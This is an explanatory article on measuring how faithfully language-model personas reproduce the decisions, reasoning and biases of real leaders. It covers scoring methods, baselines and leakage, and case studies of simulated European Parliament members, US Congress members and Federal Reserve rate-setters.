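# How Faithfully Language Models Simulate Specific Historical Decision-Makers

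## What it means to simulate a particular leader, and how fidelity is scored

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. That text includes speeches, memoirs, court opinions and transcripts, so the program can continue a text in the manner of a particular person. A user can instruct it to answer as John F. Kennedy, as a sitting justice of the US Supreme Court, or as a member of the committee that sets interest rates at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. A persona is the identity the user assigns, along with any biography, documents or examples supplied with it. A simulated leader is a persona of a real decision-maker whose decisions are on record.

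A fluent model can easily produce a Kennedy who sounds right to a casual reader, whether or not he decides as the real Kennedy did. Researchers can check a simulated leader's decisions only where the record shows what the real person decided and, preferably, why. The main worry is that a persona changes the model's voice but not its decision, so the user gets the answer the model would have given without the persona. Most of the measures described here are designed to detect this.

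### Building a persona

The simplest persona prompt gives the model only a name. In *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025) told a model in one line that it was a named member of Congress, and compared the results with those from a generic instruction to be a helpful assistant. A name can only evoke what the training text contains about that person, which is a great deal for a wartime president but probably very little for a first-term representative. For the representative, the model has to fill in from what is typical of the party or the office.

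A biography in the prompt supplies some of the missing facts, but it matters whether a person or a model writes it. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented American voters from census data and let language models write a growing share of each description. The more the models wrote, the further the simulated elections moved from the real results, until in one simulation of 2024 every state went Democratic. A real leader's biography can be checked against facts, but a summary written by a model can still introduce that model's slant into the persona.

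Retrieval puts the person's own words in the prompt. The researcher cuts speeches, testimony and transcripts into short passages, and a second program converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program converts each question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and places them in the prompt before the question. *A Persona-based Rate Action Index* (Helm and Dassori, 2026) combined a biography with up to five retrieved statements per question. A researcher can see exactly which passages were used and can restrict them to what the person had said by a given date. However, a leader facing something new has no earlier remarks on it to retrieve, and public remarks may differ from private reasons.

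Some personas use richer or more unusual material. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, put the full transcript of a two-hour interview into the prompt, so their method works only for people who can be interviewed. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, left out the name and described each Supreme Court justice by scores on fourteen tendencies in legal philosophy, which a model had derived from the justice's past opinions.

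Fine-tuning is the most invasive method because it alters the model itself, by continuing its training on the person's record. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) fine-tuned models on transcripts from an appeals court, a school board and a district council, adding labels for what each speaker was doing, such as proposing a motion or asking for clarification. Across three models, a classifier accepted the output as the right speaker's at least 50% more often after fine-tuning on the labelled transcripts than with detailed prompts alone. Fine-tuning also takes a lot of text. The smallest of the three transcript collections contained almost 200,000 words.

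### The model default

Whatever the method, the model playing the persona already has tendencies of its own. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers put it through post-training, which turns it into a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three models as they played 275 roles. The main dimension of variation ran from roles such as consultant and evaluator to roles such as ghost and bard, and the models' ordinary assistant character was almost at the consultant end. Among the traits closest to that character were calm and methodical in one model and patient and diplomatic in another, which suit an adviser better than they suit quite a few heads of government.

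For scoring, the model default is what the same model decides or says on the same question without a persona. Researchers measure it by removing the persona and asking again, but they have to leave enough information about the situation for the model to make a comparable choice. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) kept each fictional character's name, location and factual memories but removed personality and motives. For a famous leader, the name would have to be removed too, since "Kennedy" is already a persona. The fair comparison is probably an unnamed president with the same briefing papers.

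Zhang and colleagues found that the default action already fell within the range the persona supported at about three-quarters of decision points. Depending on the model, 80 to 86% of the characters' actions fitted the persona, but only 7 to 18% both fitted it and differed from the default. A score based on fit alone would therefore have greatly overstated the persona's effect.

When the persona and the model's default disagree, answers may drift back toward the default, either over the course of a conversation or on particular kinds of question. In *ANIMASK*, characters rarely acted more mildly than the persona called for when it called for yielding, waiting or pressing on, but they did so one time in five when it called for force, threats or deception. Some of this difference comes from the scale, because errors in the top category can only be toward milder action. The pattern is still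 worth watching for in simulations of people whose job includes ordering the use of force.

### Choices, reasons and errors

Choice fidelity is how often the simulation makes the decision that the real person made. Reasoning fidelity is how closely the simulation's reasons, questions and weighing of evidence match the person's documented ones. Bias fidelity is whether the simulation makes the person's characteristic errors without adding others. A simulation can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a single score for "likeness" hides important differences.

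Suppose a senator votes against a trade bill because of one factory in her state, and her persona votes against it because her party did. The persona has matched her vote but not her reason, so it will probably get the next vote wrong if the interests of party and factory conflict. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, offer a way to score how well the reasons match. They asked 94 people why they would or would not buy each of three sunscreens and coded reasons such as price or trust in the claims as +1 if they counted for buying, −1 if against, and 0 if they played no part. A model then had to predict the codes without seeing the people's explanations. Its reasons sounded plausible but frequently echoed the product description. Historians could code a president's memoranda in the same way, though people often write down their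 reasons after they have decided, as the sunscreen respondents did.

Similar wording is a poor substitute for this kind of coding. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) studied digital twins, each a persona built from one real person's data to predict that person's answers. A language model scored from 0 to 4 how closely each twin's reasoning matched the person's own. Twins with higher scores also predicted ratings and rankings better, but the scores had no significant relation to how similar the two explanations were as text.

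Conversely, a persona may list the right considerations in the right order and still make the wrong decision. This is forgivable when the call is close, but Zhang and colleagues report a more serious case. A character whose persona placed her own supremacy above any moral restraint affirmed this in every interview and received a perfect score, yet she backed away from a forceful act exactly as the model did without the persona. Across 546 pairings of character and model, interview scores barely predicted how much the persona changed the character's choices. Interviewing a simulated leader about principles therefore provides only weak evidence of what the simulation will decide.

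Bias fidelity is the least intuitive of the three, because a better answer can be a worse simulation. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The judges tended to favour a sympathetic defendant, although sympathy was legally irrelevant. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done. Many people would want that in a judge, but it would mislead anyone trying to predict those 31 judges. But in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 followed the law in only half of their decisions, less often than the human judges did.

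A simulation can also correct one error while adding another. The digital twins in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) knew the definitions of consumer fees far better than the people they simulated, but they also linked conservatism more strongly to opposing regulation than those people did. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that twins closely reproduced the average effect of framing (how a choice shifts with the wording of the options) but gave essentially no information about which people departed from that average. If a simulated Kennedy shows a framing effect, that may only be because people in general do. Evidence that the simulation captures Kennedy in particular would have to come from errors that he made and his contemporaries did not.

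### Why raw accuracy misleads

Scoring choice fidelity takes more than counting matches. In an invented example, a leader voted yes on 80 bills and no on 20. The model votes yes every time by default, so it matches 80 of the leader's votes. With the persona, it gets 8 of the 20 no votes right but changes 3 of the yes votes to no, so it matches 85.

| | Right on the 80 yes votes | Right on the 20 no votes | Accuracy |
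|---|---|---|---|
| Model default | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| Persona | 77 | 8 | 85% |

An accuracy of 85% sounds like a close likeness. Yet a model that had never heard of the leader would score 80%. What the persona adds is its skill over the default, meaning the share of the available improvement that it delivers:

skill = (persona accuracy − default accuracy) / (1 − default accuracy) = (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25

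A skill of 1 means a perfect record, 0 means the persona does no better than the default, and a negative score means it does worse. In this example, the default makes 20 mistakes. The persona corrects 8 of them and introduces 3 new ones. That is a net gain of 5 out of 20, which is again 0.25.

Skill should be reported alongside the share of departures caught, where a departure is a decision on which the real person differed from the default. Here that share is 8/20, or 40%. A persona that caught 5 "no" votes and spoiled nothing would also score 85%, as would one that caught 15 and spoiled 10. All three have a skill of 0.25, but they are very different simulations for someone who wants to know when a leader will break ranks.

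The persona's lead over the default could also be luck. The two disagree on only 11 of the 100 votes, so the comparison rests on those 11. The persona is right on 8 of them, and a fair coin would do at least that well about 11% of the time.

A baseline is a simple rule that a simulation must beat before its score shows anything. The model's own default is one baseline, but a persona may beat it and still lose to another. The toughest baseline depends on the setting. Helm, Chen and colleagues compared their predictions of votes in Congress with the most common vote overall and the most common vote in the member's party. For interest rates, where one decision tends to resemble the last, a natural baseline is persistence, which repeats whatever happened at the previous meeting.

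The mix of cases matters as much as the baseline. Zheng and colleagues tested ten models on Supreme Court cases, asking for the position of a justice in the majority half of the time and a dissenter the other half. Without a profile, the models took the majority's side 91% of the time, so they were right on only 9% of dissents. A profile of the justice's legal philosophy raised accuracy on dissents to 41% but lowered it on majority opinions to 83%. On an even mix, overall accuracy rose from 50% to 62%. If the same rates held for a justice who dissents in one case out of five, the loss on majority votes would cancel the gain on dissents almost exactly, and the profile's skill over the default would be about zero. The profile carries information about dissenters, but whether it improves the forecast depends on how often the person dissents.

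A persona can change many of a model's answers without making them match what the person would have done. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the same models with human survey data and found that choosing the version that responded more strongly to personas could make the fit to real people worse. Adjusting the confidence of the models' answers corrected most of this, but errors in the ordering of groups remained.

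### Telling personas apart, and telling them from the person

Researchers also test the language that a persona produces, because decisions are scarce. A leader may have faced two crises in a career but will have left thousands of sentences. Helm and Dassori applied this idea to personas of Federal Reserve officials. They measured likeness in two ways, both using a classifier, a program that learns to sort items into categories.

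Identifiability measures whether a classifier can tell which persona gave an answer. All the personas answer the same questions, and the classifier sees one answer at a time. With n personas, a blind guess is right 1/n of the time, or about 6% for 17 personas. The personas as a group are identifiable if, for every one of them, the best classifier has an error rate below 1 − 1/n, the rate for guessing. The condition applies to each persona separately because a good average can hide a few that no classifier could tell apart.

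Detectability puts one persona next to its own original. The classifier now gets a mixture of real statements by the person and statements generated by the persona, and has to say which are which:

detectability = 1 − R(best classifier) / R(chance)

With equal numbers of genuine and simulated remarks, guessing is wrong half of the time, so R(chance) is 0.5. If the best classifier is wrong 38.5% of the time, detectability is 1 − 0.385/0.5 = 0.23. Detectability runs from 0, where the classifier does no better than chance, to 1, where it makes no errors, so lower is better. The score should be compared with a floor slightly above 0, because two batches of one person's genuine remarks may also differ. Helm and Dassori measured that floor at 0.15 on average, which corresponds to an error rate of 42.5%.

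A persona needs to be both plausible as the original and distinguishable from other people. If a simulated Kennedy quoted his inaugural address in every reply, any classifier would identify him as Kennedy but also detect the simulation. A simulated cautious official might easily pass for the original, but also for a dozen colleagues. Merrill and Srivastava make the same distinction with different measures. For their best-scoring fine-tuned model, classifiers rated 61% of the generated remarks as plausible for the intended speaker, but picked that speaker out from the others only 33% of the time.

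A low detectability score may overstate how closely a persona matches the leader's language. The "best" classifier is only the best of those the researchers tried, typically simple ones that work on embeddings, and a stronger one might find differences that it missed. The usual procedure also makes the task easier by giving the persona the opening words of a real statement to complete, which supply part of the topic and phrasing. Both measures concern language, so a persona could pass each of them and still get every vote wrong.

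### The person's own inconsistency

People asked the same question twice do not always give the same answer, and a simulation can hardly be expected to match a person's answers more closely than the person does. The scoring described so far does not account for this, because it treats the person's decision as the one correct answer. Researchers who work with living subjects can measure this consistency by repeating the questions. When Park and colleagues did so after two weeks, participants repeated 81.25% of their earlier survey answers. The simulations matched 68.85%, giving a normalised accuracy of 0.85 (68.85 / 81.25). The revised abstract of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* puts the interview-based figure at 83%. Other digital-twin studies can draw on similar retests, such as the public dataset that *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) uses.

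The same correction can go into the skill formula. If the invented leader, voting afresh on the 100 bills, would repeat only 90 of the votes, the room for improvement over the default shrinks from 20 points to 10, and the persona's 5-point gain gives a skill of 0.5 instead of 0.25.

A simulation's accuracy can exceed the person's retest consistency. Suppose a person gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two of their answers will agree with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A simulation that always gave the usual answer would match the person 90% of the time, compared with 82% for the person's own earlier answer. A simulation with a normalised accuracy of 1 may therefore still have room to improve.

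Nobody can run the retest with a dead leader. Kennedy leaned toward an air strike on Cuba on 16 October 1962 but announced a naval blockade on 22 October, which suggests that even this heavily studied decision could have gone another way. Archives cannot show how likely that was. Kennedy had also heard six days of argument by the time of the announcement, so the change is not a clean measure of inconsistency. If a simulation chooses the air strike, it may be an inaccurate model of Kennedy, or its choice may be one he would have made on another day. The choice counts as an error in a choice fidelity score in both cases.

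### Leakage and the training cutoff

Most of these tests are backtests, which run the simulation on past decisions and compare its output with what happened. A backtest is less reliable when information about the real outcome reaches the simulation, a problem called leakage. The training data may include news reports, court opinions or history books that cover the decision. The persona description may mention the decision, as nearly any biography of Kennedy mentions the blockade. Retrieval may pull up a speech in which the person explains a vote a week after casting it.

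Publication dates need as much care as speech dates. The Federal Reserve releases transcripts of its rate-setting meetings about five years after the meetings. When Helm and Dassori filed the transcripts by meeting date instead of release date, the accuracy of their forecasts rose from 0.69 to 0.75. The gain came from documents that no forecaster could have read at the time.

Leakage through the training data is harder to see, but researchers can test for it. A model's training data contain nothing from after its training cutoff, so the model cannot have learned of later decisions from that data. A researcher can therefore compute the persona's skill over the default separately for decisions made before and after the cutoff. A sharp fall in skill after the cutoff suggests that the earlier score rested partly on memory. The comparison should use skill rather than raw accuracy, because the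 default may also remember outcomes and the later decisions may be harder to predict. There are usually few later decisions, so the test is often weak.

A model may not use an outcome even if it is in the training data. Li and colleagues chose the 2024 election for their main test because it fell after most models' training data ended. They then ran the 2016 and 2020 elections, which the training data presumably covered at length, and the simulated electorate drifted left in much the same way. Researchers need to test for leakage in each case because they can't assume it or rule it out from dates alone.

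Other precautions hide or change details of past cases. Zheng and colleagues withheld the justices' names, which stops a model from looking up a known justice's vote, although the facts of a published case may still reveal who won. Partly for this reason, Posner and Saran used an experimental case with altered facts, and *Silicon Formalism* gives the same justification for preferring experiments to real cases. But when the subject is one particular leader, nobody knows what that person would have decided in an altered case, unless the person is alive to be asked. This leaves no clean test for Kennedy, because his real decisions all predate every model's cutoff and there is no known answer for an invented one.

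## Recorded votes: simulated legislators

Legislatures record more decisions by named people than almost any other institution. Roll-call records show how each member voted, so a researcher can score hundreds of simulated legislators on the same bill. But most legislators vote with their party most of the time, so a model that uses only party labels can score nearly as well as one that accurately simulates each individual.

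Two early simulations date from 2024. *Simulating The U.S. Senate* (Baker and Azher, 2024) staged debates among six simulated members of the Senate Intelligence Committee. GPT-3.5 wrote the senators' profiles, and Marco Rubio's included the phrase "advancing economic growth and strengthening America's role in the world", which could describe most senators' goals. A high school government teacher and a former congressional staffer rated the debates for believability, with averages between 6.4 and 8.1 out of 10, but the study did not compare the debates with the senators' actual behavior. *Political Actor Agent* (2024) used language models to simulate a legislature and predict real roll-call votes.

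### The European Parliament in 2024

*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) tests simulated legislators on 27,770 individual decisions by 710 members across 47 votes from 2024. According to the paper, *Political Actor Agent* had outperformed earlier methods, but researchers had tried such agents only on the two-party US system. The European Parliament is useful for studying individuals because its members answer both to a European group, such as the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), and to their national party, which chooses the candidates for the next election. The study includes only votes that had both an official press release and a debate of their own, which excludes the votes on migration and asylum because they shared one joint debate.

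A large and a small version each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 simulated the members. Llama's stated training cutoff is before the first vote, held on 16 January 2024, though its training data may include earlier votes on similar proposals. Qwen's developers have not disclosed a cutoff. Each persona was either a short list of attributes (name, gender, age, birthplace, country, European group and national party) or a summary of the member's Wikipedia article.

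Describing the proposals was harder because titles such as "Driving licences" contain little information, the legal texts were too long for the prompt, and press releases mention mostly the good points. The researchers instead used the speeches that each group's representative gave before the vote. They machine-translated the speeches, shuffled them, and replaced the names of politicians, parties and groups with placeholders. The model received arguments on both sides and had to infer which ones its member would accept. It then answered for, against or abstain, either immediately or after writing out its reasoning.

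About 77% of the real votes were for, 17% against and 6% abstentions. Because the outcomes were so uneven, the researchers scored the models by weighted F1. For each outcome, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions that were right with the share of real cases it found. The weighted score averages the three F1 scores according to how common each outcome is. Always predicting "for" is right 77% of the time but scores only 0.666, because its F1 is zero for the other two outcomes. The best simulation, the large Llama with the attribute list and written reasoning, scored 0.793. Using F1 in place of accuracy in the skill formula gives it a skill of about 0.38 over always predicting "for".

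The best simulation's lead shrinks against a stronger baseline. The researchers trained a small text classifier to judge whether each group's speaker was for or against the proposal, then assigned that stance to every member of the group. This scored 0.762, and measured against it, the best simulation has a skill of about 0.13. The baseline had the advantage of using the speaker's group, which the placeholders hid from the personas. But it came close to the best simulation even though it used no other information about individual members.

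### Where the persona changes the vote

To measure the model default, Kreutner and colleagues replaced the persona with a generic instruction to be a helpful assistant. Both large models then backed 43 of the 47 proposals and the small Llama backed 46, so the default is almost the same as always predicting "for". Their votes were closest to those of S&D and Renew, the liberal group, though 47 proposals are a small sample for placing a model politically. *Uncovering political bias in large language models* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison using 2,701 motions in the Dutch parliament and 10,584 in the Norwegian one.

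Even with personas, the best simulation predicted too many votes in favour. Its scores varied widely between groups, which are listed here roughly from left to right. The last column applies the skill formula to the two scores before it.

| European group | Always "for" | Best simulation | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 0.521 | 0.711 | 0.40 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 0.909 | 0.924 | 0.16 |
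| Greens/European Free Alliance | 0.768 | 0.867 | 0.43 |
| Renew | 0.901 | 0.900 | −0.01 |
| European People's Party | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.18 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 0.283 | 0.592 | 0.43 |
| Identity and Democracy | 0.135 | 0.529 | 0.46 |

Kreutner and colleagues emphasise the raw scores, which are highest for centre-left and progressive groups and lowest at both edges of the spectrum. They conclude that models are worse at reproducing views that diverge from their own leanings. But the S&D and Renew personas added almost nothing to the scores of the model without a persona, because it voted for nearly everything and so did the members of those groups. Personas added most for the two far-right groups, where the model without a persona was usually wrong. The improvement there was large, but the model still got a great many votes wrong.

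Some of the errors at the edges look like drift toward the default, while others look like caricature. The simulated Conservatives and Reformists backed laws on the energy performance of buildings and on urban wastewater that the real group opposed, which fits drift. The simulated Identity and Democracy group opposed laws on ozone-depleting substances and waste shipments that the real group supported. Here the model exaggerated the group's opposition, probably because of a stereotype that far-right groups oppose environmental law in general. For a single leader, such caricature would be as damaging as drift, and a researcher who looked only for drift would miss it.

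The simulations failed most clearly at predicting abstentions. The best simulation almost never predicted one. The best Qwen setup predicted more, but only 13% of its predicted abstentions were right, and it found fewer than 10% of the real ones. Abstaining is often tactical. A member whose national party and European group disagree may abstain to avoid defying either, and opposition groups can abstain more freely than a governing coalition can. The prompt contained arguments about the proposal but nothing about coalitions or candidate lists, so the poor predictions are unsurprising.

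The speeches may have pushed the model toward "for", since about two-thirds of them supported the proposal. As a test, the large Llama rewrote each speech to argue the opposite, using only the information in the original. Without a persona, it then backed 32 proposals instead of 43. With personas and no written reasoning, its score fell only from 0.772 to 0.753. When given personas, the model must therefore have used what each proposal was about as well as the balance of the arguments.

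But personas from S&D, Renew and the Greens hardly moved, while those from the Left and the two far-right groups switched to "against" much more often. Kreutner and colleagues take this as a sign that a persona's position is less stable when it conflicts with the model's default. Alternatively, members at the political extremes may decide more case by case, so new arguments ought to change their votes. Results from the small Llama give the first explanation some support. Its Identity and Democracy personas switched in both directions, with medians of about 14% of votes going from against to for and 15% going the other way. This is hard to explain as a response to the arguments, because most of the rewritten speeches had turned negative.

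Weak results at the political extremes also depend on what the prompt contains. In *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025) gave models the speech each member had made in the debate. GPT-4o then predicted 86% of votes correctly for Identity and Democracy and 84% for the Conservatives and Reformists, compared with 75% for the Left and 66% for the Greens. Far-right members are apparently easy to predict once they have explained an objection, but this is of little help in predicting what a leader will do before the leader has spoken.

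### A person or a party label

Kreutner and colleagues also removed attributes from the persona to see which ones mattered, using the small Llama model to save computing time.

| Persona | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Name only | 0.681 |
| Name and age | 0.674 |
| Name and country | 0.684 |
| Name and European group | 0.718 |
| Name and national party | 0.722 |
| All attributes | 0.728 |

Adding only the national party to the name produced nearly nine-tenths of the improvement that the full list did. For both far-right groups, the name and national party worked better than the full list. This agrees with political scientists' view that members of the European Parliament answer above all to their national party. It also suggests that the model was mostly simulating a party. But a larger model might know more about the individuals. Given only a name, the small Llama mentioned the right European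 group at least once for just 150 of 653 members.

One result suggests that the models simulated individual members and not just their parties. Personas from the same party did not all vote alike, and the median variance of their votes within national parties was 0.11, compared with 0.13 for the real members. But some of this variance must be chance, because the models gave the same persona different answers across three identical runs in about 13% of cases. Similar variance also doesn't show that the personas that broke ranks belonged to the members who did, and Kreutner and colleagues do not report whether they did.

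One of their examples shows how a label can mislead. On the Nature Restoration Law, the model played a member from the Irish party Sinn Féin, who sat with the Left. The persona argued fluently for the law, condemned those trying to block it, and voted in favour. The Left as a group voted for the law, but the real member voted against it. The written reasoning fits the group's position well, and a reader could not tell from it that the vote is wrong.

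Party predicts recorded votes so well that even good evidence about the individual may not do better. In the data that Yang and colleagues assembled, members voted with the majority of their group 95% of the time on average. They tested on equal numbers of votes for and against, which makes the task harder. On that set, GPT-4o was right 84.2% of the time when given the member's own speech. A rule that ignored the individual and copied the majority of the member's group on the same vote was right 88.3% of the time, though it can't be used to forecast because it requires knowing how colleagues voted.

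A study of Swiss politicians found similar results with a newer model. In *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction*, Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues (2026) asked models to place 225 members of the lower house on a scale from 0 (right) to 10 (left), and compared the answers with scores derived from 1,000 recorded votes. Their method gave GPT-5 a summary of each member's committees, canton and affiliations, and the prompt warned against relying only on the party. The estimates were off by 0.58 points on average, while assigning every member their party's average score was off by 0.30. The party averages had a large advantage because they came from the real voting scores, and a left-right score is much coarser than a vote. But the estimates also leaned toward the middle, with one Social Democrat who scored 9.0 placed at 7.1.

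### The digital twin of Congress

Helm and colleagues took a less direct route, in which the persona never casts a vote. They gathered more than three million posts by members of the US Congress on Twitter, now X, and used a small Llama 3 model to write new posts in each member's name. The method for predicting votes on a bill has four steps:

1. ChatGPT writes 20 questions about the bill from its abstract and an official summary.
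2. For each question, the program retrieves the member's most similar earlier post, and the persona writes 20 new posts in answer.
3. The researchers convert the posts to embeddings and use the differences between members' answers to place all the members on a map.
4. A classifier predicts a member's vote from the real votes of the nearest members on the map.

In the last step, the classifier learned from nine-tenths of the members' votes on a bill and predicted the remaining tenth, so the result shows how well the method predicts missing votes when most are already known. Its median accuracy across 13 bills was 0.87, compared with 0.62 for a map built from the retrieved posts alone, so the model added a good deal of information to the posts. That information could be knowledge of the individual member or of what Democrats and Republicans generally say about such a bill.

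A simple baseline is to predict that each member will vote as most of their party does. Helm and colleagues report that the map sometimes did worse than this rule, as on the American Rescue Plan of 2021, roughly matched it when parties held together, and beat it when they split. The result on split votes is the best evidence here that the map captures more than party membership. It probably overstates the map's advantage a little, because for each bill the researchers reported whichever of five neighbourhood sizes had worked best. They acknowledge that this inflates the accuracy of both maps, and the party rule has no such setting to give it a similar boost. Helm and colleagues also cite an older classifier, built on news articles without any personas, that averaged 0.9 on votes in earlier Congresses.

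They then tried to predict which senators would cross party lines, using the House vote on the same bill. Each senator receives a flip score:

flip score = 1 / (distance on the map to the nearest House member of the same party who crossed party lines)

Across four bills, senators with higher flip scores voted against their party more often, and the relationship was nearly linear. This is a rare attempt to score dissent separately. But every senator whose party had no defectors in the House gets a score of 0, and those parties probably held together in the Senate too. Part of the trend may therefore reflect the difference between united and divided parties rather than differences between individual senators. A better test would compare, within divided parties only, the scores of senators who defected with those of colleagues who did not.

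### What votes against the party would show

Only votes where a legislator departs from the party line can show whether a model is simulating him or just his party, and such votes are rare. CalMatters (2026) places Juan Alanis, a Republican in the California State Assembly, near the top of its ranking of mavericks, yet he breaks with most of his Republican colleagues only 7% of the time. Over 100 votes, a rule that he always follows his party would be right 93 times. A persona that correctly predicted four of his seven departures, but also predicted five that didn't happen, would be right 92 times.

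The share of departures caught is therefore more informative than overall accuracy, and researchers could pool departures across many members to get a large enough sample. They could also score one member's persona against the votes of a colleague in the same party. If the score stays the same, the persona contains nothing specific to the member that helps predict votes.

Even a persona that correctly predicted a legislator's departures from the party line might be reflecting the district more than the individual. Alanis represents a district with only slightly more Republican voters than Democrats, and his colleagues accept his votes for Democratic bills for that reason. In *PoliticalSim* (2026), which simulates elections and legislatures, party discipline and constituency interests both strongly influenced the simulated legislators' behavior. A fair baseline for an individual persona would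 therefore include the district's voters as well as the party, and it would be harder to beat than any of the baselines in these studies.

The direction in which a legislator breaks with the party also matters. *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress* (2026) studies majority-party members who vote against bills they prefer to the status quo. A standard statistical model that infers ideology from votes places the left-wing House Democrats known as the Squad among the party's relative moderates. When the model allows for protest votes, it ranks them as the most liberal members of Congress. A moderate and a member of the Squad can both vote against the same Democratic bill, one because it goes too far and the other because it doesn't go far enough. The flip score counts both as crossing party lines, so a lobbyist could not tell from a high score which way the bill has to change to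 win the senator back.

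## Recorded rate decisions: simulated central bankers

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) has twelve voting members: seven governors of the Federal Reserve and five presidents of its regional banks. They meet eight times a year to set a target range for the interest rate that banks charge each other on overnight loans. They usually move the rate by 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points) at a time. Commentators call officials who lean toward higher rates hawks and those who lean toward lower rates doves.

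Each meeting sets an interest rate, so researchers can measure how far off a simulation was as well as whether it was right. But members vote against the committee's decision only about one time in twenty, which makes them even harder to tell apart by their votes than legislators who are loyal to a party. A simulation can therefore predict the committee's decisions well without representing individual members accurately.

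### A simulated meeting

In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) built a committee of twelve personas, all played by GPT-4o. Each simulated meeting has seven steps:

1. The program collects figures on inflation, jobs, growth and markets, along with the committee's last statement, recent news and reports on regional business conditions.
2. It builds a persona for each member from a biography, known policy leanings and recent public remarks, with the latest speeches counting most.
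3. Each persona privately recommends a rate, gives its reasons and states its confidence from 0 to 100.
4. In the first round of discussion, the personas give their reading of the economy without naming a rate. Junior members speak first.
5. In the second round, they state the rates they now favour.
6. The chair's persona proposes one rate. The others signal support, discomfort or an intention to dissent, and the chair may revise the proposal.
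7. The members vote. The proposal passes if fewer than half of them dissent. If a majority dissents, the committee's median preferred rate becomes the decision.

The program treats each member's view as a bell curve centred on the preferred rate, and confidence determines the width of the curve:

spread = 25 basis points × (1 − confidence) / confidence

A member who is 50% confident has a spread of 25 points, while one who is 85% confident has a spread of about 4. Members with a narrower spread move less when they hear an argument. In the runs for April 2026, all twelve personas reported average confidence between 80 and 85%. This uniformity seems to reflect a tendency of the model more than the confidence of the twelve people it simulates.

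### The backtest against simple rules

Kazinnik and Sinclair simulated 218 meetings from February 2000 to June 2026. Before each meeting, they reset the simulation to the real interest rate, previous statement and membership, so a mistake at one meeting could not carry over to the next. The simulated rate missed the real one by 8.3 basis points on average. The simulation also matched the real choice to raise, cut or hold the rate in 91% of decisions, with any simulated change below 12.5 basis points counted as a hold.

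The committee left the rate unchanged at 144 of these meetings, so a rule that always predicts a hold is right 66% of the time. Relative to that rule, the simulation has a skill of about 0.73, which is high. It correctly identified 39 of 40 rises and 29 of 34 cuts, while the rule misses every rise and cut. The simulation's advantage is smaller when error is measured in basis points. The rule is off by 12.6 basis points on average, and its prediction is within 25 basis points of the real rate at 88% of meetings, compared with 94.5% for the simulation.

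Always predicting a hold is a weak rule when the committee is in the middle of a series of rate rises. Persistence, which predicts a repeat of the previous decision, is harder to beat. Kazinnik and Sinclair do not report it, but Helm and Dassori report that it was right on 25 of the 32 meetings from 2022 to 2025. Extended to June 2026, it is right on 28 of 36. Kazinnik and Sinclair's results by period imply that their simulation was right on 29 of the same 36, so a dozen personas and two rounds of discussion did about as well as persistence over those years.

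Resetting the simulation before each meeting also makes the task much easier. In slides from March 2026, Kazinnik and Sinclair showed a chained test of an earlier version, in which each simulated decision became the starting point for the next meeting. Errors spiked whenever the committee changed course. In *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*, European Central Bank economist Holm-Hadulla (2026) noted that accuracy was much lower in this test. Compounding errors could explain the lower accuracy, but so could the coarser economic data used in the chained test, which often came from the previous year.

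### Memory and hindsight

GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023, so it could have read about most of these decisions. When Kazinnik and Sinclair asked it to state each decision from memory, with no economic data in the prompt, it gave the right rate change for 97.2% of meetings. They nevertheless conclude that memory does not explain the backtest. The backtest's average error was 8.2 points for the 196 meetings before the training cutoff and 9.1 points for the 22 after it, and chance could easily explain the difference. Nine of the ten largest errors came at meetings whose decisions the model had recalled correctly, including the emergency cut of March 2020.

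The recall figure probably mixes memory with lucky guesses, unless the model had seen some news from after its cutoff. The figure appears to cover all 218 meetings, which would mean the model failed on only six. It would then have been right about at least 16 of the 22 meetings after the cutoff, although it should have known nothing about them. Guessing "no change" would have been right for exactly 16.

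A bigger problem with comparing errors before and after the cutoff is that the later meetings were easier to predict. Between November 2023 and June 2026, the committee cut the rate six times, from 5.375% to 3.625% (the midpoints of the target range), and left it unchanged at the other 16 meetings. Predicting no change at every meeting would have produced a total error of 175 basis points, or about 8 per meeting.

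| | Meetings | Simulation's average error | Error of predicting no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 196 | 8.2 | about 13.1 |
| After the cutoff | 22 | 9.1 | about 8.0 |

The simulation's error was more than a third smaller than the simple rule's before the cutoff, but slightly larger after it. Leakage would produce this kind of drop in skill, which is not visible in the raw errors alone.

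Part of the drop comes from how error is measured. The simulation produces unrounded rates such as 3.56%, so it is off by a few basis points even when it correctly predicts a hold, while the rule of always predicting a hold has no error at those meetings. Scoring only whether each decision was a rise, cut or hold avoids this problem. From September 2023 to June 2026, a period with just one extra meeting, the simulation was right on 18 of 23 decisions and the rule on 17. That is a skill of about 0.17, compared with 0.78 for all earlier meetings.

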